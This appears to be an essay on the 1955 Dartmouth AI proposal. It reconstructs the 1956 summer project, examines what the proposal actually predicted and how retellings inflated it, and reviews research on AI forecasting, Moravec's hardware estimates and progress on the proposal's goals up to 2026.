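# The 1955 Dartmouth proposal as a lesson about overconfident AI forecasts

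## The proposal, the grant and the summer of 1956

The Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence brought mathematicians, engineers and psychologists to Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. Historians usually date artificial intelligence (AI) as a field from that summer. In the popular version of the story, a few brilliant men believed they could make machines think in a single summer, and failed. Sandra Peter (2024) tells it this way in *AI was born at a US summer camp 68 years ago* and treats it as the first case of a recurring overconfidence.

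People cite the episode as a warning about forecasts. They reason that if the founders of the field could misjudge its difficulty so badly, a confident date from a present-day expert deserves little trust. That date is usually for human-level AI, a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks a person can. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, combines the misjudged difficulty with a dated forecast in a short history. It says that many people in 1956 expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, that they had underestimated the problem, and that the funding later dried up.

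### The four authors

The funding request is dated 31 August 1955 and bears four names. John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had the idea for the gathering. He had written his doctoral thesis on differential equations and was dissatisfied with his early attempts at a theory of machine intelligence. One of them described the brain and its surroundings as finite automata, idealised machines that step between a fixed number of states. The mathematician John von Neumann urged him to write it up, but McCarthy decided it was a bad idea and dropped it, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He did not learn to program until 1955.

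Marvin Minsky, a Junior Fellow in mathematics and neurology at Harvard, had helped build a simple learning machine out of artificial neurons in 1950 and had written his Princeton thesis on neural nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM. He and another engineer had designed the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use, and he had used IBM's machines to simulate networks of nerve cells. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories was the most eminent of the four. He had founded the statistical theory of information, applied logic to the design of switching circuits, proposed a chess program in 1950, and built a mechanical mouse that searched a maze for a goal.

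One of McCarthy's two motives was annoyance with *Automata Studies*, a volume for which he and Shannon had begun collecting papers in 1952. Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't hint at machine intelligence. In his memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy called many of the papers "pedestrian". Few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently. He therefore chose an unmistakable name for the summer study, "artificial intelligence", to "nail the flag to the mast". In 2007 he conceded that the volume contained a famous paper by the logician Stephen Kleene and that he had no right to complain.

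The second motive came from a summer study on a defence topic that McCarthy had heard of. It was run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, and he understood that it had gone well. He reasoned that several people working on AI full time for a summer might also make significant progress. In the 2007 interview he called that hope "very much over optimistic".

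### What they proposed

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They named seven topics and expected "a significant advance" on at least one problem by the end of the summer.

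1. Automatic computers: the authors thought existing machines were perhaps too slow and too small to match the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs.
2. Language: a computer might learn to manipulate words by rules of reasoning and rules of guessing, which the authors suspected made up much of human thought.
3. Neuron nets: researchers needed more theory on how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts.
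4. The size of a calculation: a machine can solve many problems by trying every possible answer, so the field needed a measure of efficiency that would rule such methods out.
5. Self-improvement: a truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself, and some schemes for this already existed.
6. Abstractions: someone should sort out the different kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from what it senses.
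7. Randomness and creativity: creative thinking might be ordinary competent thinking with a little randomness added, under the guidance of intuition.

A research plan from each author followed. The four did not define artificial intelligence in the proposal proper. Later writers often quote it as defining the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, but that sentence comes from a mailing list that McCarthy sent round after the summer. Some copies of the proposal now have the list bound in at the back. A program that plays a decent game of checkers meets this definition, so it sets a much lower bar than human-level AI.

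### The money

The four asked for $13,500, according to the budget in the proposal, though later accounts give other figures. McCarthy remembered $15,000 in 1987, and Judith Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000. The budget itself contains a mistake, because the items listed add up to only $13,000: $7,200 for six salaries, $1,400 for two graduate students, $2,400 for travel and rent, $850 for secretarial and organising costs, $600 for further travel and $550 for contingencies.

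The Rockefeller Foundation was doubtful from the start. When McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, in June 1955, he was unsure that the foundation would fund anything so visionary. Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences there and had written a book with Shannon, was also restrained and left the decision to Morison. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks instead of $13,500 for two months. He explained in a letter of 30 November 1955 that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly". He was willing to make "a modest gamble" on it but not to risk a substantial sum.

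McCarthy gave the small grant as one reason the summer fell short of the plan, but it cannot have been the main one. In 1987 he doubted that the group had spent even the $7,500, and in *The Dartmouth Workshop* he put most of the blame on the participants, who had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". The timing of the grant probably did more harm than the amount. McCarthy remembered the money as coming in December, after most people had made their summer plans, and later thought they should have aimed for 1957. IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND helped by supporting their own researchers' attendance.

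### Eight weeks in Hanover

Much of what historians know about the summer comes from notes taken by two men. Ray Solomonoff was a young researcher from Technical Research Group, a New York firm. Trenchard More was a student whom Rochester sent in his place for three weeks because Rochester was busy with IBM's next computer, the 704. More's *Report on the 5th and 6th Week* (1956) covers the second half of July. Grace Solomonoff, Ray's wife, used both sets of notes, along with letters and interviews, to reconstruct the events in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. She openly says that she gives her husband the largest part, but nobody has better evidence for dates and attendance. Dartmouth has little material because the college did not formally sponsor the event. Rauner Library's *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), which draws on the college's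 archive, describes "a rolling series of talks and meetings" with changing participants.

The plan for one group to work together all summer had weakened before anyone arrived. In late May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven people, only six of whom were due to stay for the full period. Shannon, Rochester and Oliver Selfridge, a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, were due to come for four weeks. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were already writing programs that solved problems in logic, were due to come for two. In the end, two of the six, John Holland and Donald MacKay, did not come at all, and Newell and Simon stayed a few days.

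The summer project ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Solomonoff listed twenty people who attended at some point. Some retellings, including Peter's, mention 47 "invited" people, but these seem to be the names on McCarthy's later mailing list, which included people who were merely interested. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff stayed throughout, and between three and about eight people turned up on a given day. For two weeks, More kept a register. For 16 to 20 July he listed four people: Solomonoff, McCarthy, himself and Tom Etter, but not Minsky. Seven came the following Tuesday, including the British cybernetician Ross Ashby and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, and by Friday there were three.

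They had the top floor of the mathematics department to themselves. On most weekdays they met in a classroom, where one of them led a discussion of his own work. One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the department's dictionary. Ashby talked about his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself at random until it became stable. Solomonoff noted that it kept no memory of earlier solutions, and More pointed out that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. The *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of Solomonoff's papers, lists his notes on seven of these discussions between 23 July and 15 August.

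On 7 August, ten days before the workshop ended, McCarthy was still looking for a problem that everyone could work on together. He suggested chess, possibly on the IBM 704, but no joint project followed. Solomonoff recorded the reactions. Shannon was interested but saw little relevance to artificial intelligence. Selfridge did not think much of chess but would go along with it. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had a checkers program, thought checkers would do as well. Rochester preferred exercises from a probability textbook but would accept chess if nothing better came up. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own idea, geometry. Julian Bigelow, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, would tolerate chess or any other approach, but he was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could become within a few years.

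Bigelow's remark matters to the story of collective overconfidence because it shows that at least one participant doubted progress would be quick. When he led a session on 15 August, he was wary of talking vaguely and hoping to turn the talk into machine language later. Solomonoff noted that McCarthy shared this worry.

Solomonoff wrote that August that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He had written a report and had it copied, which he marked as very important. He had also met some interesting people and learned "how poor most thought in this field is". He conceded that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on more and more interesting special problems. This is one man's view, and he wanted a general theory of learning, while most of the others preferred narrow, well-defined tasks. In his own summary, More was positive and named many people who had influenced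 him.

### What came out of it

Newell and Simon brought the most advanced work. Their Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, searched for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. They had largely built it before the summer project began. The bibliography of *Executable Archaeology* (2026), a paper on reviving the program, dates their RAND report on it to 15 June 1956, a few days before the start. McCarthy recalled that only this team and Samuel had results from running programs, while he and Minsky "had theories". His account leaves out Rochester, whose nerve-cell simulations had also run.

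Minsky contributed a plan for a program to prove theorems in plane geometry. It would draw the figure and try to prove only statements that held true in the drawing, which would avoid a vast number of useless attempts. Rochester took the plan back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, who had a working prover by 1959.

McCarthy said that he invented alpha-beta pruning, which became a standard technique in game-playing programs, when he heard Alex Bernstein of IBM describe his unfinished chess program. If a program using this technique finds that a move lets the opponent capture its queen, it can reject the move without examining the opponent's other replies. Bernstein was not persuaded by the idea. McCarthy acknowledged that the credit is uncertain, because Samuel's program and Newell and Simon's chess program used some form of it.

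McCarthy also took home an idea from Newell and Simon, who stored formulas as lists, a form of data that can grow, shrink and follow the structure of a logical sentence. He disliked the programming language they used, and tried to add lists to Fortran, an IBM language. That work led him to begin Lisp, which he designed for AI work, by the autumn of 1958.

*An Inductive Inference Machine*, a paper Ray Solomonoff (1956) circulated that August, described a machine that would learn to make predictions from worked examples. McCarthy worried about how long the machine's searches would take. Minsky later credited the paper with turning him from neural nets to symbolic methods, and Solomonoff developed its ideas into a general mathematical theory of prediction.

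McCarthy called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences. He thought the main product was the idea of AI as a branch of science with its own name. In 2006 he wrote that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized at Dartmouth".

Nobody wrote a final report, although everyone on McCarthy's mailing list had been promised one. Minsky had expected it to be easy. When he recommended Solomonoff to the other organisers that spring, he called him a "best buy" because a man who filled notebooks so incessantly would do most of the writing for them. McCarthy meant to present several of the summer's papers at an engineering symposium in September 1956, but he missed a deadline, and only the paper on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester's group reached the proceedings. In November he sent Morison a copy of Solomonoff's paper,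 and Morison replied that the foundation was pleased to see some of the thoughts worked out so fully.

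## What the proposal predicted and whether the prediction failed

The Dartmouth proposal makes its prediction in one sentence, the last of its opening paragraph. The sentences before it give the size of the study, a conjecture and an aim, none of which is a forecast. Most retellings nevertheless treat the fact that nobody built a thinking machine in Hanover as a failed prediction.

### The conjecture, the aim and the forecast

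McCarthy and colleagues took it as a working assumption that people can "in principle" describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They didn't say when anyone would write such a description, only that one was possible, so nothing that happened in 1956 could have refuted the conjecture.

The proposal states that "an attempt will be made" to discover how a machine could use language, arrive at abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve itself. This commits the authors to trying, but not to any result. Even complete success would have required only knowing how to build such machines, not building them.

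The proposal gives its forecast only after this. The authors write "We think that a significant advance can be made" on "one or more" of the four problems, "if a carefully selected group" of scientists spends a summer working together. "We think" makes this an opinion, with no probability attached. An advance is less than a solution, and "one or more" means that progress on one of the four problems would be enough. The "if" matters most, because it limits the forecast to a carefully selected group working together for a summer.

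Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, therefore classify the paragraph as a plan, meaning a claim that certain people will reach a stated goal if they carry out certain steps. A timeline prediction, by contrast, is a claim about when a milestone will be reached. If nobody carries out a plan, the missed goal is only weak evidence about whether the plan would have worked.

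The Dartmouth proposal did not define a "significant" advance, and it named neither a task for a program to perform nor a person to judge the result. Alan Turing had been much more specific five years earlier, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018). Turing gave a year (2000), a memory size (a billion binary digits) and a success rate for a machine trying to pass as human in conversation, so anyone could check his forecast when the time came.

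### How the sentence grew in the retelling

Peter writes that the scientists were "convinced they could solve the problem of machine intelligence in a single summer". This turns an opinion into a conviction, an advance into a solution, and one problem out of four into the whole of machine intelligence. It also leaves out the proposal's condition. The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* instead changes the conjecture, saying that the proposers "hoped to prove" what they had assumed.

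The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a weaker claim in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, her introduction to a 1960 paper by Minsky. She quotes the aim and the forecast exactly, calls the organisers optimistic, and concludes that the meeting "did not succeed in producing such dramatic advances". Even this slightly overstates the forecast, since the organisers wrote "significant", not "dramatic".

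Other early forecasts have also been exaggerated in retelling. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of them to their original sources. One was Simon's statement, which Peter also quotes, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear that he meant human-level AI. Even so, Muehlhauser regards 1956 to 1973 as the peak of AI hype.

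### What the authors hoped for

There is some evidence that the Dartmouth authors hoped for more than they wrote. McCarthy remembered hoping for a "breakthrough towards human-level AI", which is much bigger than an advance on one problem. Similarly, Ray Solomonoff said in a 2006 interview quoted by Hertog (2026) that he thought McCarthy expected them all to work together and "get something really going by the end of the conference".

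Both men were looking back fifty years. Armstrong and his co-authors advise judging a prediction only by what the forecaster wrote at the time, because people tend to misremember their predictions as correct. McCarthy remembered being more wrong than his text shows, which makes him more believable on this point. But decades of hearing about AI's early overconfidence may have affected his memory.

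The research plans attached to the proposal are better evidence because they date from 1955, though they are less familiar than the opening. *AI Magazine* omitted them for brevity when it reprinted the proposal in 2006. Brooks notes that McCarthy presumably wrote the opening pages, so the plans are where the other three authors describe their expectations in their own words.

Minsky came closest to promising a result by a set date. He wanted to design a machine that learned by trial and error, and he hoped to have a model of it "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer" by the summer of 1956. He called his existing scheme "very tentative". He argued that the machine would progress painfully slowly unless it could form abstractions of both what it sensed and what it did, and link the two so that it could anticipate the effect of an action. It would then build a model of its surroundings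 and try out solutions in the model before acting.

Hertog attributes this last sentence to McCarthy and cites it to show that he was "bullish", but in the full proposal it is Minsky's. Minsky hoped only to have a design almost ready for programming when the summer began, whereas her article implies that the goal was a working machine by the end of it. Even his more modest hope seems to have been too optimistic, since by August 1956 he was promoting his geometry program instead. In a later tribute that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he wrote that none of his early theories of learning in neural networks had "seemed likely to lead to high-level kinds of idea".

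Rochester was far more cautious. He wanted to make a machine show originality, a problem he had worked on sporadically for about five years. He could find out how the brain does it and copy that, or choose a class of problems that require originality and write a program to solve them. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually, but that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". That remark is hard to reconcile with the story that the four expected to finish in a summer, since it went to the foundation under all their names.

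Rochester also said it was "too early to predict" how far he would get by the following summer. His one firm promise was to finish and write up some computer experiments testing a theory of how the brain forms concepts. He seems to have kept it, as his group's paper on simulating nerve cells appeared that September.

Shannon proposed two topics and gave no dates for either. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The other was a series of model brains, each matched to an artificial environment. He observed that people discussing machine intelligence often thought of the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, but he proposed to start with simple environments and work up by easy stages.

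McCarthy wanted an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, as an English speaker can when describing his progress on a problem, but he wrote only that he hoped "to try to formulate" one. In 2006 he recalled that his ideas about expressing common sense in logic had been too ill formed to present at Dartmouth, and that he had needed another two years. He still wanted systems that could reason about their own methods of reasoning, but admitted that he still had no specific proposals.

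Together, the plans describe open-ended research, with hopes but few commitments. Armstrong and his co-authors judged the predictions very wrong but did not find the full proposal excessively optimistic.

### Three readings of the forecast

The Dartmouth proposal did not predict that a summer's work would solve AI, although it is popularly read that way. That prediction would have been false, and Rochester's plan contradicts it.

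Read literally, the proposal predicted that a selected group could make a significant advance by working together for a summer. This was never tested, because no such group formed. Only three people stayed throughout, and in *The Dartmouth Conference* McCarthy recalled "no real joint work". People already working on AI mostly continued with their own approaches, and those who mainly worked on other things did not start on AI. McCarthy had tried to narrow the task, telling Morison on 26 May 1956 that the group would concentrate on "devising a way of programming a calculator to form concepts" and generalisations, although this might change once they met. In August he was still looking for a common problem.

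The experience of the three who stayed is at most a partial test of the prediction. Minsky and Ray Solomonoff often discussed Solomonoff's work on induction, which led Minsky to change his approach. This suggests that working together was useful, but not that ten people working together would have produced an advance.

On the loosest reading, which ignores the condition, the prediction came true if anyone there made a significant advance on at least one of the four problems. Whether anyone did is arguable. The Logic Theorist solved problems of a kind then reserved for humans, and Newell and Simon compared its output with records of how students had tackled similar problems. But they had largely built it before they arrived, and Minsky's geometry program was only a plan.

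The best candidate for a significant advance is Solomonoff's paper on induction, which bears on how machines could improve themselves. He wrote 175 pages during those weeks, but the general theory that grew out of them seemed much less important in 1956. Simon later remembered the work as "a very imaginative proposal", but according to Grace Solomonoff it did not influence Simon. A judge that August would probably have seen a promising sketch, while someone who knew the later theory could reasonably call it a significant advance, and the proposal gives no rule for deciding between these judgments.

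In his Computer History Museum interview, McCarthy himself called the hope for "substantial progress in a summer" over-optimistic. That hope is close to what the proposal says, so his criticism applies to the proposal itself and not just to the exaggerated version of it.

### Whether the missing group excuses the forecast

McCarthy's explanations mostly concern the organisation of the summer. In his account of October 2006, he said there were three reasons it did not go to plan, but he listed only two, the small grant and, as the main reason, the participants' separate agendas. Neither concerns the difficulty of AI. He had given the same two reasons in a talk on 16 July 2006, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

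McCarthy did say that "AI was harder than we thought" at the fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth, which had ended the day before that talk, according to Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell uses the remark to explain decades of disappointment in the field, not the outcome of one summer. The difficulty of AI could be the missing third reason, but that is a guess, and it cannot replace the reason McCarthy called the main one.

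If money and agendas were to blame, the forecast can be defended on the grounds that the proposal predicted what a group could do together, and the group never worked together. But the organisers had good reason to doubt that it would. Shannon warned in the proposal that he might not be able to attend for the full two months. The organisers also asked participants what they would like to work on, and set aside time for them to work individually and in small groups, so separate agendas were part of the design. Minsky nevertheless bet the other organisers, wrongly, that by the time the project started they would all have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters".

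The organisers were therefore wrong to expect the condition to be met. They overestimated how readily independent scientists would drop their own work for a shared problem. This mistake does not show that they underestimated the difficulty of AI, which people usually cite the case to prove.

The geometry program gives some idea of what a united group might have achieved. Gelernter had a narrow problem, a clear plan, McCarthy as a consultant and a large company behind him. Even so, the work took from September 1956 until about 1959, more than ten times as long as the summer project. Ten people at Dartmouth might have agreed on a good design in eight weeks, but they would probably not have finished a program that formed concepts. If a "significant advance" required a working program, the proposal does seem to have underestimated the work, but it did not state that requirement.

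### A request for money

McCarthy and his co-authors also wrote the sentence to persuade a foundation to fund them, which is another reason not to read too much into it. In June 1955, McCarthy and Shannon met Morison and discussed what kind of proposal might get funded. Applicants in that position have an incentive to sound confident.

A reader commenting on Armstrong and his co-authors' case study compared the proposal to an industrial project estimate, because it specifies the scope, effort and schedule. The reader added that people commonly adjust such estimates to fit the deadline and budget, when they should work upwards from the task and its risks. Fitting the estimate to a deadline may well explain the choice of "a summer". McCarthy was copying the format of the RAND summer study, and the proposal does not explain why an advance should take two months rather than two years.

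The objection does not show that the applicants privately expected less than they wrote. McCarthy said he had hoped for more. If they had cared only about the money, they would also have had good reason to remove Rochester's remark about "generations" and Shannon's warning about his attendance. The need for funding probably influenced the project's length and the vagueness of its goal more than it influenced their optimism.

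## Why the authors were confident, and what they got wrong

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) try to explain why capable people believed the Dartmouth forecast. The paper covers five well-known predictions about AI. They classify each one by type and method, then assess how much an informed reader should have trusted it when it appeared. Their 2013 case study was a draft of one part of this paper.

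### A plan backed by experts

They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and distinguish four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones, as Turing did when he named the year 2000.
- Scenarios state what will follow if certain conditions hold. For example, human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans state that people who take certain steps will reach a goal, for example that they can build an AI by scanning a brain and simulating the scan.
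- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles or the field as a whole, such as the claim that AI first needs a new theory of knowledge.

People can support any of these by any of six methods. A causal model works out the result from known causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as with Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computer chips' power. The outside view means forecasting a case from how similar cases, called its reference class, turned out. The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

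Armstrong and his co-authors think the Dartmouth plan rests on expert judgement and an outside view. They argue that if anyone in 1955 could be an expert on machines that did not exist, the four men who proposed the plan could. They also think all four had probably received direct feedback about what computers could do. That matters because, in the research they cite, experts judge well mainly on repetitive tasks with quick feedback. But McCarthy had only learned to program in 1955, and programmers learn little from programming arithmetic about how long it takes to program an abstraction.

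The outside-view argument is implicit in the proposal. The four had often made a simple model of a complicated problem, improved it, and ended up with a useful result or a working machine. AI looked like another problem of that kind. Armstrong and his co-authors admit that this reconstruction is subjective and do not assert that the four reasoned this way.

McCarthy did use one outside view when he took the success of RAND's summer study as a sign that a summer study on AI would work. RAND's study was the only case in his reference class, and it resembled the Dartmouth project in format but not in subject.

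### What a reader could know in 1955

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that people could have foreseen an outcome once it is known. To counter it, Armstrong and his co-authors judge a forecast only on what people knew at the time.

By that standard, they find the confidence plausible. The four authors' record supported it, and computers were already doing long calculations that had been skilled human work. Logic, semantics and information theory had advanced quickly, and nobody had a strong reason to expect them to slow down. Researchers also had not yet recognised Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is that much of what people find easy, such as seeing and moving, is hard for computers, and vice versa. Without knowing this, a reader would naturally rank tasks by how hard they feel, and expect parsing an English sentence to be easier for a computer than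 advanced mathematics.

Armstrong had gone further in a short post written after he first read the full proposal, *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*. He wrote that the rational belief in 1955 would have been that AI was "probably imminent". One reader replied that Moravec's paradox had always seemed obvious, and another asked how the first reader could distinguish that impression from hindsight bias. A third objected that statisticians had been studying how to learn from uncertain data for two hundred years and already knew that logic could not cope with the real world. The third objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns published work rather than someone's memory of what seemed obvious. Statistics is not among the proposal's seven topics, although neuron nets and guided randomness are.

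The 2014 paper lists three doubts that were available in 1955. First, philosophers had long pointed out how complex and subtle the mind is. Second, the early successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems, in which case progress would slow. Third, Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes, so anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and his co-authors write that this assumption was "not obviously wrong, but neither was it obviously right". Morison at the Rockefeller Foundation and Bigelow at the summer project also had doubts.

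The Dartmouth proposal contains a good deal of humility about which parts might turn out to be hard, although some critics conclude that it would have seemed ideal with more. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that their idea of thought as the manipulation of words had "never been very precisely formulated". They called their conjecture about creativity "clearly incomplete" and the results on neuron nets partial. Rochester allowed for "generations" of work on originality. Only the forecast itself lacks such detail, since it does not state which problems the authors expected to solve first.

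### The outsider who did better

The paper compares the four authors with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI. In *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote for RAND in 1965, he attacked AI research and likened it to alchemy. He saw the field repeating a pattern of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade as well. He argued that human language is ambiguous, that people rely on context, and that they recognise objects partly through unconscious processes.

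Armstrong and his co-authors consider much of Dreyfus's 1965 critique astoundingly prescient, and correct for the right reasons. Yet they think a sensible reader at the time would have found it somewhat implausible, because an outsider was dogmatically contradicting the experts. They judge that Dreyfus proved more reliable than the Dartmouth proposal, although the proposal should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure. They recommend less certainty from everyone rather than more trust in outsiders, who are usually wrong. They also think the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have watched for the cycle Dreyfus described.

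The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Dartmouth authors. Dreyfus wrote ten years later and could look for patterns in a decade of AI research, whereas the proposal came before the field existed. He also made a large mistake in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines with them. Armstrong and his co-authors object that by 2014 the best chess programs could beat every human player and computers could translate most passages intelligibly. Today's language models are even stronger evidence against him.

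### Informal concepts and formal models

The paper's main lesson is that human terms in a formal model hide complexity and give an illusion of understanding. Its authors think the Dartmouth group understood certain concepts informally, captured part of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed the rest would follow.

Their discussion of another prediction contains a good example in SHRDLU, a program from about 1971 whose vocabulary included "red", "block" and "pick up". It could respond sensibly when told to pick up a big red block, but it had no grasp of those concepts outside its own small world. A reader who saw those words could easily credit the program with more understanding than it had.

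Moravec made a related criticism in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He thought McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made a "giant mistake" by expecting full intelligence from "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", because most human intuition is unconscious.

Both criticisms fit McCarthy's later work in logic better than they fit the proposal. Minsky wanted a machine that built up abstractions from what it sensed and did, and Shannon wanted to begin with simple environments. Neither thought it would be enough to write down what people consciously know. The lesson does apply to the proposal's estimate of effort, because the short phrase "form abstractions" gives no hint of how much work it involves.

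### Unfinished tasks and late projects

The 2014 paper states that all the tasks in the proposal "were much harder to accomplish than they claimed", and that none had been completed. But the proposal's four authors forecast only an advance, so completion is the wrong test of their forecast. The paper carefully explains why someone might have expected AI to be easy, but it does not establish that the four authors expected this.

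The reader of the 2013 draft who compared the proposal to an industrial project estimate also questioned the reference class used for the outside view. He wanted it to consist of ambitious scientific and industrial projects. His examples included Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which failed, and the Manhattan Project, which produced a bomb, so such projects don't always fail. But large research projects often run late, and a forecaster who started from them would have expected a summer to be too short.

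The 2014 paper offers support for this view. The Dartmouth authors were estimating their own work, and the paper cites research on why people underestimate the time their own tasks will take. It also notes that managers can often estimate a project's length quite well as long as they are not directly involved in it.

Another reader defended the four because computing was new in 1955 and the examples that came most easily to mind were of fast progress in new fields. AI turned out to be one of the new fields hardest to make progress in, but they could not have known that. The two readers reach different forecasts from the same evidence because they choose different reference classes, and the outside view has no rule for choosing between them. Research projects seem the better reference class for a request to fund ten people for two months. That comparison suggests that the schedule was too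 short, which is a much more ordinary mistake than misjudging the nature of intelligence.

### Whether machine capacity was the obstacle

The proposal makes one technical claim that later evidence can test, which is that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write good enough programs.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing capacity would match a human brain. He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

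An IBM 704, the computer McCarthy suggested for the chess project, ran at roughly 4,000 to 40,000 instructions per second, depending on the instruction. The shortfall was therefore a factor of 2.5 billion to 25 billion, or about 31 to 35 doublings. Moravec writes that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war. At that rate, the gap would take 62 to 70 years to close, so counting from 1956 it would close between 2018 and 2026.

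Nobody in 1955 could have made this calculation, which also depends on a disputed estimate. Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the retina, and that efficient programs could imitate neurons in groups of about a thousand. Simulating every neuron would take more computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1970s he reached a figure of only 10¹² by another method, and that people thought even that was horribly pessimistic. Using that lower figure would shorten the wait by about 13 years. The doubling time also fell, to 18 months in the 1980s and about a year by the late 1990s, so Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to have enough power by about 2008. But even with the lower estimate, the 704 was too slow by a factor of at least 25 million.

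The four authors had one relevant figure, Turing's billion binary digits of memory, which was about 13,600 times what the IBM 701 had. Like them, Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming, but he expected computer memory to grow first.

Moravec's paper suggests a deeper problem with the claim, which is that capacity and programming are not separate obstacles. When ordinary computers ran at about 10 million instructions per second, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 million, new programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Faster machines had reduced what people had to work out themselves. People still had to invent the learning methods, so the authors were right that better programs were necessary, but they did not foresee how much those programs would depend on bigger machines.

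### The proposal's goals in 2026

The 2014 paper's statement that none of the tasks had been completed is now out of date. In *How did the 1955 plan for AI go?*, Petrovic (2026), a consultant, surveys the public record up to September 2026 and finds that the most progress has been in language. Language models converse and write code by predicting text statistically, without the formal rules of conjecture that McCarthy wanted to devise.

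The record on abstraction is mixed. According to Petrovic, models trained on text and code form abstractions that carry over between exams, programming languages and bodies of code. Models that predict what will happen in a physical scene do worse. He cites a test from May 2026 in which such models attempted a simple manipulation task. They succeeded about 50% of the time in the normal setting, 12% when the agent's colour changed and 6% when the background's did. A person would hardly notice these changes, so the models had evidently not separated the task from its appearance.

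The third goal was for machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and here the 2014 paper's own example is out of date. Armstrong and his co-authors distinguish grind, where enough work will reliably reach a goal, from insight, where someone must have an unexpected idea. They think people can predict grind quite well, but not insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved.

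Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, after running several independent checkers, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

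Claude worked repeatedly on the proof for months under expert guidance, according to an account cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge directed the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The proof does not show that anyone could have predicted its date, so the paper's point about forecasting still holds. But if a machine can supply some of the ideas, more computing allows more attempts at an insight, which makes the line between grind and insight less clear.

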